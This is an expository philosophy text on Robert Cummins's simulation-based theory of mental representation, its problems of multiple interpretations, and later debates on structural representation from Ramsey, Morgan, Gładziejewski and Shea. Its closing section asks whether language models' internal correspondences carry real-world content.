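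A defender of functional roles could reply that correspondence under an interpretation is just one more pattern of relations. Cummins's response was to expect less of the notion of meaning, which on his account is only a name for what an interpretation provides. This answer is reasonable for calculators, but it doesn't explain what gives a thought its content, a question he had set aside.

The difference matters most in answering a challenge from Stich. A computer responds only to the physical form of its symbols, so we can explain everything it does without mentioning what they mean. The challenge is to say why we should treat them as representations at all. Cummins thought functionalists had no good answer, because they expected representation to help cause behaviour. On his account, representation lets us see what the machine is doing. He compared interpretation to a pair of glasses through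 which a pool table appears as a set of arrows, each giving the momentum of a ball, with everything irrelevant to mechanics left out. Similarly, the right interpretation of an adding machine leaves out everything except the addition, though Cummins had no doubt that other interpretations would reveal other functions in the same machine.

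## Why simulating one function means simulating many others

Once we have one interpretation of a machine, we can make others by relabelling. Suppose the machine satisfies *g*, and an interpretation *I* matches *g* to some function *f*. Suppose also that *f* is isomorphic to another function, *f′*. Then there is a one-to-one mapping *h* such that *f* takes *a* to *b* exactly when *f′* takes *h*(*a*) to *h*(*b*). For any input *x* and output *y* of the machine, these three statements are equivalent:

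1. *g*(*x*) = *y*
2. *f*(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*)
3. *f′*(*h*(*I*(*x*))) = *h*(*I*(*y*))

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because *I* matches *g* to *f*, and statements 2 and 3 are equivalent because *h* matches *f* to *f′*. So statements 1 and 3 are equivalent. This is Cummins's condition for instantiating a function, applied to *f′* rather than addition. The new interpretation applies *I* and then *h*. In the Tower Bridge picture, this adds another span above the top one and makes the towers taller, but leaves the machine unchanged.

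### One device, several functions

A simple example is a device with five states, *s*₀ to *s*₄, arranged around a dial. To combine two states, it starts at *s*₀ and moves forward as many places as the number in one state's label, then as many as the number in the other's. Combining *s*₂ with *s*₄ moves it six places, once around the dial and on to *s*₁. If each state stands for the number in its label, the device adds modulo 5, meaning it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by five. The table gives this reading and two others.

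| State | Read as *n* | Read as 2*n* modulo 5 | Read as 3ⁿ modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *s*₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *s*₂ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| *s*₃ | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| *s*₄ | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| *s*₂ with *s*₄ gives *s*₁ | 2 + 4 = 1 | 4 + 3 = 2 | 9 × 4 = 3 |
| Function | addition modulo 5 | addition modulo 5 | multiplication modulo 11 |

The doubled reading works because doubling two numbers and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then doubling. The powers of three work because multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Their remainders on division by 11 also repeat every five steps, as the dial does, because 3⁵ is 243, which leaves a remainder of 1. The device therefore multiplies modulo 11 within the set {1, 3, 4, 5, 9}.

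In *Structural Semantics*, a dissertation on theories of this kind, Johnson (2002) distinguishes cases where several mappings connect the same two structures from cases where one structure maps onto several others, and considers the second kind more serious. The powers of three are an example of the second kind, because they change which function the device computes. The doubled reading is an example of the first, because the device still adds modulo 5 but *s*₁ now stands for two. So knowing that the target is addition modulo 5 doesn't settle what the states represent. An ordinary adding machine doesn't have this problem if its states have to stand for all the whole numbers from zero up, because only the usual reading then preserves addition.

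The proof implies that the device simulates many functions, but not that it simulates every function. There are 120 ways to assign the digits 0 to 4 to its five states. Four of these assignments make it an adder modulo 5, and the other 116 make it compute other functions. Each function corresponds to four assignments, so the device simulates 30 functions in all, out of the 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, functions that take two of these digits and return one. It can't simulate multiplication modulo 5 under any of the 120 assignments, because zero times any digit is zero, and no state of the device yields itself when combined with every state. Unlike the arguments about rocks and walls, this one leaves a fact about which functions a device simulates, though that fact concerns a set of functions rather than a single one.

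The slide rule, which engineers used before electronic calculators, puts this kind of relabelling to practical use. It has two scales that slide along each other, and it can only add lengths. But its makers placed each number at a distance from the 1 mark proportional to the number's logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so adding two lengths multiplies the numbers. If the scale from 1 to 10 is a metre long, the mark for 2 is at 30.1 centimetres and the mark for 3 is at 47.7. Laid end to end, these lengths reach 77.8 centimetres, where the mark for 6 is. If the scales were marked in centimetres instead, the same movement would add 30.1 and 47.7.

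An ordinary adding machine can also multiply powers of two. If each numeral *n* stands for 2ⁿ, then 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32.

### When the interpretation does the work

Cummins didn't want every mapping to count as an interpretation. In *Interpretational Semantics* he first considers the most permissive rule, that any one-to-one mapping counts. We can pair each line of the addition table with the line of the multiplication table that starts with the same two numbers, so "2 + 3 = 5" goes with "2 × 3 = 6". This mapping is one-to-one, so under that rule every adding machine would automatically be a multiplying machine. Cummins thought this plainly wrong, because designing calculators was a major achievement, and so was designing ones that multiply as well as add.

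He argued that this mapping is illegitimate because we have to do the multiplication ourselves. To read the machine's answer to 2 × 3, we look at which buttons someone pressed, work out the product and declare that the display means six. We would need a multiplying machine, or a pencil and paper, to use the adding machine as a multiplier. We also have to ignore what the display shows, because the same numeral must stand for different products. When someone enters 2 and 2, the display shows "4", which must stand for four, but when someone enters 1 and 3, "4" must stand for three.

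Requiring the mapping to be an isomorphism excludes this case, because no number behaves in addition as zero does in multiplication. (The slide rule avoids the difficulty because its scales have no zero.) But Cummins found isomorphism too weak as well. His example is the function 2π(*x* + *y*), which gives the circumference of a circle of radius *x* + *y*. We can match this function to addition on a simple adding machine by reading the buttons as usual and taking each display to stand for 2π times the number it shows. But the machine calculates only *x* + *y*, and whoever interprets the display has to multiply by 2π.

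This example depends on reading the machine's inputs and outputs differently, since the numeral "5" stands for five on the buttons and for 10π on the display. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, calls a reading uniform if each symbol stands for the same number as an input and as an output. His example is a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, which doubles the length of a row of strokes. If *n* strokes stand for *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. If one stroke stands for zero, two strokes for one and so on, the same machine computes 2*n* + 1. If we use the second notation for inputs and the first for outputs, it computes 2*n* + 2, but that reading is not uniform.

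Cummins could have excluded the 2π case by requiring uniform readings. Adding zero leaves every number unchanged, but no number *b* makes 2π(*a* + *b*) equal *a* for every *a*, so nothing could serve as zero. The requirement would be reasonable for a machine that can take a displayed total as its next input. But it wouldn't exclude any of the readings of the five-state device, or the reading of an adding machine as a multiplier of powers of two.

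Cummins therefore made two claims that are hard to reconcile. He accepted that a system that simulates *f* is bound to simulate many other functions, but he denied that instantiating *f* is enough to instantiate every function isomorphic to *f*. The composition proof doesn't make these claims contradictory, because it shows only that applying *I* and then *h* preserves structure. Both claims can be true if some structure-preserving mappings don't count as interpretations, even when we construct them from a mapping that does.

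Cummins made representation a consequence of simulation. So if we tried to reconcile the claims more simply, by restricting only instantiation and allowing any isomorphism for simulation, the mappings excluded from instantiation would still provide contents.

### Direct interpretation

Cummins thought that only direct interpretations should count, meaning the relatively trivial mappings that leave the computation to the system. He had no definition of directness, but he proposed two necessary conditions for it and called both shaky. The interpretation must not have the target function built into it, and it must not ignore the machine's actual inputs and outputs.

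A lookup table gets around the ban on building in the target function. An adding machine has a limited number of buttons and displays, so we could write out a huge table that gives the product for every possible calculation. Someone would have to multiply to make the table, but anyone could then use it without multiplying. Cummins considered the reply that looking something up in a table is itself a form of computation, and thought it had some justification. But the reply would also count against acceptable interpretations, since we could write the ordinary reading of a display as a table too.

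The ban on ignoring the display is even easier to get around. The cheating interpretation only needs an extra clause under which there is no answer if the display shows "5". Users then have to check the display every time, but the machine still contributes nothing to the multiplication.

Legitimate interpretations can also take a lot of work. An adding machine that works in base 3 responds to 12 + 21 with 110. Someone used to decimals has to translate the inputs as 5 and 7 and the output as 12, which is at least as difficult as adding 5 and 7. Cummins wasn't prepared to say that such a machine doesn't add. He also noted that the effort depends on the person. With enough practice, someone might seem to read products straight off an adding machine's display, just as people learn to read a new notation or language without translating it. He concluded that how direct an interpretation is should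 depend on something like its complexity, not on what an interpreter has to do.

A limit on the complexity of interpretations would at least explain how the two claims fit together. If *I* is simple and *h* is complicated, applying one after the other is complicated, so an acceptable interpretation can lead to an unacceptable one. But the limit conflicts with Cummins's treatment of crossed wires. He accepted that a machine with "5" and "8" exchanged still adds, because we can find a mapping that exchanges them back. A further exchange is no harder to accept than the first, and a long enough series of exchanges could scramble every display. The only mapping that interpreted the machine as an adder would then be a lookup table with no pattern. The scrambled machine still adds if representation requires only that a mapping exist, but not if the mapping must also be simple.

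It also isn't obvious how to measure an interpretation's complexity. An interpretation maps displays to numbers, and to measure how complex that mapping is, we have to write the numbers in some notation. The base-3 machine's displays need no translation if we write the numbers in base 3, but quite a lot if we write them in decimal. So the measure depends on a choice of notation, which an account of interpretation was supposed to justify.

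Rescorla finds a similar problem in the theory of computation. For some sets of numbers, no program can decide whether any given number belongs. He invents a notation for such a set in which rows with an even number of strokes stand for members and rows with an odd number stand for all other numbers. A Turing machine can then decide membership by checking whether the number of strokes is even, because the notation already separates members from non-members. Rescorla excludes such notations by requiring that a mechanical procedure could determine which number each symbol stands for. However, he argues that this requirement makes it circular to define computable functions on numbers in terms of Turing machines, because the definition then relies on the idea of a computable function from symbols to numbers.

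Rescorla's requirement would be too weak for Cummins, because a mechanical procedure can multiply. Cummins needed to limit how much computation an interpretation involves, as well as require that it be computable.

Cummins nevertheless argued that there must be a nontrivial notion of interpretation, because the standard explanation of how a machine adds is correct and presupposes one. So from then on he simply assumed direct interpretation, and left it to someone else to fill the hole or set about "widening it enough to sink the ship".

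The argument is partly persuasive, because engineers do distinguish adders from multipliers without confusion. But we can make the distinction more simply by fixing the notation. If we stipulate that the inputs and outputs are ordinary numerals with their usual meanings, the adding machine adds and doesn't multiply, and we needn't mention complexity. Cummins couldn't accept this, because he had argued that the usual meanings of numerals contribute nothing to what they represent in the machine. His argument also doesn't show that a machine has only one direct interpretation. The slide rule seems to have two equally good ones, since it would be odd to deny either that it adds lengths or that it multiplies numbers.

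### Richard Nixon and Gödel numbers

Simple interpretations can also have absurd results. Cummins imagined a function just like addition except that Richard Nixon takes the place of five, so two plus three is Nixon, and Nixon plus two is seven. This function is isomorphic to addition. We can interpret an adding machine as computing it by letting "5" stand for Nixon and every other numeral stand for its usual number. This interpretation is almost as simple as the usual one, and the machine does just as much of the computation under it. If this interpretation counts, an adding machine represents anything you like.

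Cummins replied that "5" doesn't really track Nixon, because nothing that happens to Nixon has a counterpart in the machine, apart from what happens in a function made up for the purpose. Cummins thought such a function clearly isn't a proper object of simulation, but admitted he was embarrassed to have no general account of what is wrong with it. Newman had been in much the same position, since he could see that some relations were trivial but couldn't rank them by importance.

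As it stands, the reply also has the problem that it would exclude the number five, because nothing happens to five either. A better defence might be that much of what is true of five, such as its being odd, follows from its place among the sums, whereas nothing about Nixon does. This would exclude Nixon, but not other numbers.

Even if we consider only numbers, an adding machine simulates functions other than addition. Logicians assign a code, called a Gödel number, to each expression in a formal language, so that different expressions get different numbers. Suppose we write one as S0, two as SS0 and three as SSS0, where S means "the next number after". To code an expression, we could count each S as 1 and each 0 as 2, use these as the exponents of successive primes, and multiply the results. The code for S0 is then 2¹ × 3² = 18, the code for SS0 is 2¹ × 3¹ × 5² = 150, and the code for SSS0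 is 2¹ × 3¹ × 5¹ × 7² = 1,470. An adding machine that takes 1 and 2 to 3 therefore also simulates a function that takes 18 and 150 to 1,470.

*Interpretational Semantics* concedes that systems always simulate functions of this kind, whether or not the functions are familiar or interesting. Representational content is then plentiful. This is difficult to reconcile with the 2π case, because getting from "3" to 1,470 takes more calculation than multiplying three by 2π. If the interpretation requires too much calculation in the 2π case, it surely requires too much here.

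### Cheap content and the disjunction problem

Cummins thought that content could be easy to come by without harming the explanations for which he wanted representation. The Tower Bridge explanation of how a machine adds needs only one suitable interpretation. The machine also simulates a function on Gödel numbers, but this doesn't make any part of the explanation false, just as a map of one town is no less useful there if it also fits another.

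By 1996 Cummins had made the position more radical. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, describes him as holding that a representation stands equally for everything that shares its structure. He now defended the position by arguing that success and failure depend on whether a representation matches its target, regardless of what else it matches.

Johnson tests the defence on one of Cummins's own examples, a mechanical car that uses a slotted card to get through a maze. As the wheels turn, they pull the card through the car, and a pin in the slot steers. One isomorphism pairs left bends in the slot with left turns in the maze, and another pairs them with right turns, which is how the car would behave if the card were upside down. Cummins says that the card contains the correct information either way, and that a car with an upside-down card fails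 to exploit it. Johnson objects that we can't compare content with a target until we know what the content is. If any isomorphism between card and maze is enough for the card to represent the maze, no mismatch between them is possible.

Millikan makes a similar objection to his chess example. Under a suitable interpretation, the program's internal structure could represent any chess position, so something has to determine the interpretation before the structure can represent the current position correctly or incorrectly. In her view, the interpretation is determined by what the system that uses the representation was designed to do with it.

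These objections are more serious for the 1996 theory than for the original. In 1989 Cummins made representation relative to both an interpretation and a target function. Once we specify both, a given display is either correct or incorrect, but the machine itself doesn't determine either of them.

Cummins also thought that this relativity let him avoid the disjunction problem, which arises when a theory ties content to causes. Such a theory can treat every apparent mistake as the correct use of a broader content. In *Covariance II*, another chapter of the 1989 book, his example is a cat that causes someone to have the state that normally means "dog". On such a theory, the state may have meant "dog or cat" all along.

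We might reply that cats don't cause this state reliably. Cummins answered that they do if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, since exactly the same situation would produce the same result. People also make systematic mistakes, such as always taking shrews for mice.

Fodor proposed a cleverer solution, that a state caused by both mice and shrews means "mouse" because its connection with shrews depends on its connection with mice, and not the other way round. Shrews cause the state only because they look like mice, so if mice didn't cause it, shrews wouldn't either. But someone could learn to tell shrews apart and still recognise mice.

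Cummins objected that this depends on how we imagine breaking each connection. Mice and shrews both look mousy, and that appearance causes the state. If the appearance stopped causing the state, neither animal would cause it. If a disfiguring disease changed how mice look, mice would stop causing the state but shrews would still cause it. To get the result Fodor wanted, we have to break the link between the appearance and the state in the case of mice, but the link between the animal and the appearance in the case of shrews. Cummins admitted that he had no decisive answer to someone who wrote this requirement into the definition, but he doubted that such a definition still explained why the state means "mouse".

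On his own account this is not a problem, because a system can simulate one function perfectly and another imperfectly. The shrew-catcher's state may be a perfect guide to mice-or-shrews and a poor guide to mice, and both descriptions are true. To explain how well the person catches mice, we need the description under which shrews are mistakes. The other description is still true, but it doesn't make those mistakes successes at catching mice.

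Cummins asked whether this was fair, since a causal theorist could say the same thing. Such a theorist might prefer an imperfect correlation with mice to a perfect one with mice-or-shrews because mice matter to the performance we want to explain. Cummins had some sympathy with this defence but suspected that causal theorists had been trying to avoid this sort of relativity. They wanted a state to have one content, whatever anyone is trying to explain. The disjunction problem arises only for people who want that, so Cummins avoids it by not requiring a unique content.

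This is easiest to accept when somebody has already chosen the function, as people had chosen addition long before they built adding machines. Archaeologists who dug up the five-state device without any documents would have no such function to start from. They could prove that it adds modulo 5 and that it multiplies modulo 11. On Cummins's account, both proofs would be correct, and there would be nothing more to find out about what the device's states represent.

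## Attempts to fix one content by use, function or history, 1989 to 2025

If the archaeologists learned that traders had once used the five-state device to work out market days in a five-day week, they would probably conclude that its states stood for days, and drop the interpretation in terms of multiplication modulo 11. In 1989 Cummins considered a proposal that relies on the same idea, which he associated with the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske. A system may track many things under many interpretations, but according to this proposal its states represent only what they have the function of tracking.

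*Interpretational Semantics* gives a reason to find this attractive. The eggs that go into a recipe and the hollandaise that comes out could serve as symbols, but nobody uses them that way. So whether something is a representation, and not merely capable of being one, seems to depend on its use.

In Dretske's version, as Morgan sets it out in *Representations gone mental* (2013), a state represents a condition if it causally depends on that condition and if evolution or learning gave the state its role in the system because of that dependence. For example, certain cells in a frog's retina respond most strongly to small dark moving dots, but the researchers who described them in 1959 called them bug detectors. Dretske's theory supports the name, because the cells help control the frog's tongue and presumably acquired that role because they responded to bugs.

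### Cummins's reply

Cummins argued that we can't choose between interpretations by appealing to function, and he began with use inside a computing system. One computation uses another when it takes the other's result as its input. But the two then form a single larger computation, which we still have to interpret.

Suppose we connect the five-state device to a lamp that lights only when the result is *s*₀. If the device adds modulo 5, the whole machine tests whether two numbers add up to 0. If it multiplies modulo 11, the whole machine tests whether the product of two numbers is 1. Cummins accepted that the larger computation constrains interpretation, because an interpretation must now make sense of every step. We can't take *s*₀ to mean 0 when it leaves the device and 1 when it reaches the lamp, but the addition and multiplication readings both remain consistent.

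Use might instead mean something outside computation, such as a contribution to survival. Cummins imagined a robot that picks up rubbish. Its internal states correspond both to events in its surroundings and to a function on numbers that has the same structure. A robot that "thinks" it is simulating the numerical function will pick up just as much rubbish as one that "thinks" it is simulating its surroundings, because the two are physically identical. Natural selection acts on physical structure, so it can't favour one reading over the other.

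Some philosophers count a state's causes and effects outside the body as part of its role. Cummins replied that the system to interpret is then the organism plus its environment, and that this larger system will have many interpretations if it has any. The extra complexity makes workable interpretations harder to find, but it doesn't reduce them to one. He also doubted that there is a single best way to describe the environment. Mechanics and thermodynamics both apply to organisms and their surroundings, but neither describes cats or shirts as such.

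### Relations to actual things

This reply works well against someone who thinks content depends on structure and hopes more structure will settle it, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks content depends on a system's dealings with actual things. If engineers kept a robot's design because earlier models picked up rubbish, then rubbish is part of that design's history and numbers are not, because no robot has ever picked up a number. Cummins was right that selection can't detect which interpretation is correct, but it doesn't have to if the correct interpretation is defined as the one that mentions the things involved in the selection.

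Cummins could answer that we can reinterpret the history too, by mapping the rubbish and the act of collecting it to numbers and some relation among them. But reinterpreting our description of the history doesn't change what happened. Newman addressed his own problem similarly, by specifying the relation, and picking something up is a specific relation.

An appeal to history therefore rules out numbers as contents, along with anything else that the system and its predecessors never dealt with. It has more trouble with alternatives that were always present together. The bugs that the frog's ancestors caught were also food, and also small, dark and moving, so Cummins's doubt about the best way to describe the environment still applies here.

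Relying on a history of selection also has a drawback. If a copy of the robot came together by chance, it would have no such history, so on this account its states would represent nothing, even though it would collect rubbish just as well as the original.

### Function as a guide to targets

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Cummins gave function a different role from the one he had rejected. On his account, isomorphism determines a representation's content, and function determines only its target. Millikan gives the example of the visual system, whose function is to produce something isomorphic to the layout of the surroundings. Evolutionary history can explain why it has that function. Only the application of a representation to a target can be right or wrong, so the chess program's stalemate position is not wrong in itself.

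On this theory, function removes none of the alternative contents, so the structure inside the chess program still stands for everything isomorphic to it. Function does remove alternative standards of correctness. If the program was supposed to represent a chess position, it doesn't matter whether the structure also matches the seating plan of a theatre. But Johnson and Millikan pointed out that a target alone doesn't determine which part of the representation corresponds to which part of the target.

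Millikan's own theory uses function to fill that gap. A bee's dance guides other bees by a rule. If the dance turns 20 degrees, the indicated direction of the nectar turns 20 degrees the same way relative to the sun. Under a mirror-image rule, a clockwise turn of the dance would mean an anticlockwise turn in flight. That rule would preserve the relations among the angles equally well, but bees didn't evolve to fly by it. The way other bees evolved to use the dance therefore rules out a mapping that neither isomorphism nor the choice of target could rule out, but it doesn't settle whether the dance is about nectar, flowers or food.

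### How "S-representation" changed its meaning

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asked which of the internal states that cognitive scientists call representations deserve the name. He thought structural representations did, and much of the later debate focused on them. They also came to be called "s-representations", Cummins's term, although his "s" stood for "simulation". Gładziejewski's *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015) treats "structural representations" and "s-representations" as two names for the same thing and cites Cummins's 1989 book for them.

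The two ideas differ in substance. In 1989 Cummins thought it obvious that a computer's data structures don't resemble what they represent, and he required only that the changes in a system correspond to a function. Artiga (2026) roughly defines a structural representation, in the newer sense, as a mechanism that uses a correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain to accomplish a task. A calculator's display represents a number in Cummins's sense even if it guides nothing. Cummins also accepted that a state could represent many things, whereas people who believe that a rat has a map in its head usually want the map to represent the rat's surroundings specifically.

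Ramsey's test for a real representation is called the job description challenge. Morgan illustrates it with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. We could accept the physiologist's whole account of how kidneys work and still ask why any of it counts as representing. Ramsey asked the same question about theories of the mind. To pass, a theory has to show that an internal state is about something, that it could misrepresent that thing, and that its content is relevant to what it does. It must also do this without assuming a little interpreter inside the head.

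Ramsey adapted an example from Cummins's maze car. In his version, a rudder follows an S-shaped groove inside a toy car and turns the steering wheel, so the car follows an S-shaped road. Ramsey thought the groove passes the test because it guides the car by having the same shape as the road.

Ramsey thought that receptors fail his "job description challenge", the demand to show that a state functions as a representation. A receptor is a state that reliably responds to some condition, as the infrared sensor in an automatic tap responds to hands. The sensor turns the water on, as the handle does on an ordinary tap, and we can understand that job without saying that the sensor represents hands. Ramsey believed that most research on neural networks deals only with receptors. Morgan disagrees, because the distances between a trained network's activations often mirror the similarities among the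 things it classifies.

The groove's shape doesn't single out the road, since many other things have the same shape. Ramsey's solution was that what a theorist is trying to explain determines what the structure models. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no determinate content until scientists studied rats.

### Morgan's case against the distinction

Morgan mainly argues that structural representations and receptors are the same thing. He takes the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account as the most precise version of the structural view. Gallistel requires a homomorphism between an internal system and an external one, which is a mapping that preserves relations but, unlike an isomorphism, may map several things to one. He also requires that causal relations maintain this correspondence and that the internal system guide behaviour towards the external one.

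The metal strip in a thermostat, which Ramsey counted as a receptor, bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures. Even a car's oil warning light, which has only two states, shares a very simple structure with what it measures. Dretske already required a receptor to guide behaviour whose success depends on what the receptor responds to. Morgan concludes that whatever satisfies Gallistel's conditions also satisfies Dretske's, and vice versa.

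Plants satisfy both. They have internal clocks with a cycle of about 24 hours. Daylight keeps these clocks in step with the Earth's rotation, and plants depend on them to do things at the right time of day. The Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, has a clock with a 47-hour cycle that affects its metabolism but doesn't respond to any external cycle. On both accounts, the plant's clock is a representation but the cavefish's isn't. Morgan infers that structural representations may be genuine representations but are not distinctively mental.

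The oil light is the more troubling example if we want a representation to have only one content. A two-state light shares its structure with any distinction between two conditions, so shared structure rules out almost nothing. The light is about oil almost entirely because of its causal connection to the oil and drivers' use of it. A richer structure rules out more, but Morgan points out that a map of the New York subway might also match the connections among some of your neurons. We still need causation or use to rule out the neurons.

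### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski proposed a stricter job description. An internal state is a representation if it resembles its object in structure, guides action, can work without direct contact with the object, and belongs to a mechanism that can detect when the representation is wrong. He offered these as sufficient conditions, not as a definition, so there may be other ways to represent.

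He accepted that structural similarities are everywhere, but he counted only those that the mechanism's success depends on. If we change the shape of the groove or the track, the car may crash. The groove's resemblance to the track therefore explains the car's success, while its chance resemblance to a river in another country does not.

The requirement that a representation work offline, without direct contact with what it represents, is meant to exclude cases like a key and a lock. The key opens the lock only if their shapes match, but we wouldn't say that it represents the lock. The groove meets this requirement in a weak sense, since the track acts on neither the groove nor the steering wheel. Morgan denies that the groove can work offline in any sense, because the car's motion drives the groove. A more advanced car would meet the requirement in a strong sense if it contained a miniature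 car and miniature tracks and used them to compare different grooves before it set off.

To meet the condition on errors, the car could have sensors along its sides. After a certain number of bumps, it would stop and switch to another groove. It would detect that the groove was wrong without comparing the groove with the road.

On Gładziejewski's account, the groove's content is the kind of track on which it would guide the car successfully. This settles the problem with Cummins's maze car, in which left bends in the slot could correspond to either left or right turns. The steering connects each bend to a turn in one direction, so the car would get through only one of the two mirror-image mazes. If someone puts the slotted card in upside down, it represents the mirror image of the maze and misrepresents the real one.

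The groove still fits every track of the right shape and size, so at most it represents a kind of track. Its content also depends on what we count as success. Gładziejewski ties success to processes that keep an organism far from thermodynamic equilibrium (roughly, alive), but this doesn't apply to a toy car. If someone had built the car to test crash barriers, it would succeed by hitting them, and the same groove would represent a different track.

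### Shea's exploited correspondences

The philosopher Nicholas Shea tried to supply an objective standard of success in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. According to Rupert's (2021) commentary of the same title, Shea holds that a system has a task function if it performs a task reliably in a range of circumstances and natural selection, learning or the system's own persistence has stabilised that performance. On this theory, a state's content comes from whichever correlation or structural correspondence best explains how the performance became reliable and was stabilised.

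Shea requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement into two parts. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states. Suppose neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to match some pattern in the environment. The shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the correspondence must help explain the system's success. Relations among a frog's neural states might match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

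Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain with cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), another commentary on the book, explains that these cells form a map because their tendency to be active together varies with the distance and direction between the places they stand for. The cells aren't laid out in the brain like those places, and such a layout wouldn't by itself make them a map. In several models of route planning that Williams cites, the rat uses the links between the cells to find the shortest route before it moves.

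Requiring exploitation rules out numbers, asteroids and the colours of neurons. It also helps with the frog. As Williams explains, frogs kept their disposition to snap at small black flying things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects. Their size and colour don't explain why the disposition lasted, so a frog that catches a black pellet has made a mistake. But this leaves both "fly" and "nutritious object" as possible contents. A frog that caught something nutritious other than a fly would be right if the content is "nutritious object" but wrong if it is "fly".

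Rupert objects that cognitive science isn't fundamentally about success. If people see the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, they are more likely to include "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. Scientists would explain this by appealing to representations, yet including "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. Rupert thinks cognitive scientists are trying to explain any pattern of behaviour that departs from what we would expect if the factors under study made no difference. Shea replies that in many central cases task functions do pick out what needs explaining. Stabilising processes favour outcomes that a system can achieve in varied conditions, and computing with states that correspond to the world is a good way to achieve them.

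People also use their representations of words for reading, where they can succeed or fail, but Rupert doubts that the content could come from there. Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and processing may differ too much between the two cases. If Rupert is right, Shea's theory fixes a content for only some of the states that scientists call representations.

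### Five kinds of objection

Critics have raised five kinds of objection to structural representation. Only one kind, about content, bears directly on whether a structure represents one thing or many. The other four, if they succeeded, would show that structural representations don't exist or don't matter to a science of the mind.

Some objections are a priori. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that psychological terms apply only to whole animals, so it makes no sense to say that part of a brain represents anything. Defenders reply that science can find the same property in a whole and in its parts. For example, planets rotate and so do their atoms. Defenders can also say that "represent" has a technical sense when scientists apply it to parts of the brain.

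Other objections concern function. Marco Facchin argues, in the same spirit as Morgan, that some receptors satisfy all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. If receptors aren't representations, the conditions aren't sufficient for representation. Defenders could look for another condition, or say that maps have richer structure than receptors. They could also accept that these receptors are representations. This seems the simplest answer, since most single neurons that respond to a stimulus would still fail the conditions.

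Critics first question why there should be any content at all, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin call the hard problem of content. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Hutto (2019) argue that a structural similarity can help a system succeed without being about anything. Defenders answer that when we call a rat's map accurate, we describe a real fact, that the rat's success depends on how well the map matches the maze. If critics want to reserve the word "content" for people, defenders are willing to call this property "schmontent".

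Defenders still have to explain which content a map has, and they have two answers. One is to combine structural representation with another theory, such as one based on biological function, and use that theory to determine what the map is about. This rules out only the alternatives that the other theory excludes, and structure does little to determine content. The other answer, Gładziejewski's, is to take the content from the conditions under which the map would lead to success. This rules out every correspondence that makes no difference to the task, but it doesn't distinguish between contents that would lead to success in exactly the same conditions.

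Another objection is that theories without representations explain cognition better. The favourite example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and gradually close a valve. We can predict what will happen from equations for the arms and the engine without using the concept of representation, even though we could say that the angle of the arms represents the speed. Defenders reply that the two kinds of explanation are compatible, since such equations might describe how a group of neurons works as a map.

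Finally, people who agree on the best theory can disagree about whether it involves representations. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Gładziejewski thinks that the model behind these predictions can meet his four conditions, because its structure mirrors the causes of the input and the brain can detect the model's mistakes through prediction errors. Opponents accept the theory but describe the same model without calling it a representation. More generally, Artiga finds it unclear, on any interpretation of structural representation, whether the concept can play the role that recent theories require of it.

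### Structural correspondences in language models

Williams applies Shea's theory to large language models that process only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that such a system can't learn what words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so it seems unable to represent one. A structural correspondence might avoid this difficulty, since a structure can match something it has had no contact with.

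Researchers have found several such correspondences. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in activation space along which a model's activations followed the order of historical events.

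Williams warns against concluding that these models represent colours or dates. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of text share some of the structure of the colours. A model might exploit only the correspondence between its activations and the text, and its activations might match the structure of the colours as a side effect. Many researchers think this alternative is true, unlike the reading of an adding machine in terms of Gödel numbers.

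Some evidence suggests that models are sensitive to relations among their activations. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) studied a model answering questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model added a list of numbers to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the model was dealing with China, the answer became "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases. Even where it worked, the relation could hold between countries and their capitals or between the words for them.

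To choose between these, we need to know what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to decide what counts as success, and a language model's history is its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text. At this stage, a false continuation counts as a success if the text contains it. Many models are then trained further using people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as honesty. Williams argues that the truth of the answers helps to shape these models, so they can have the task of giving true answers.

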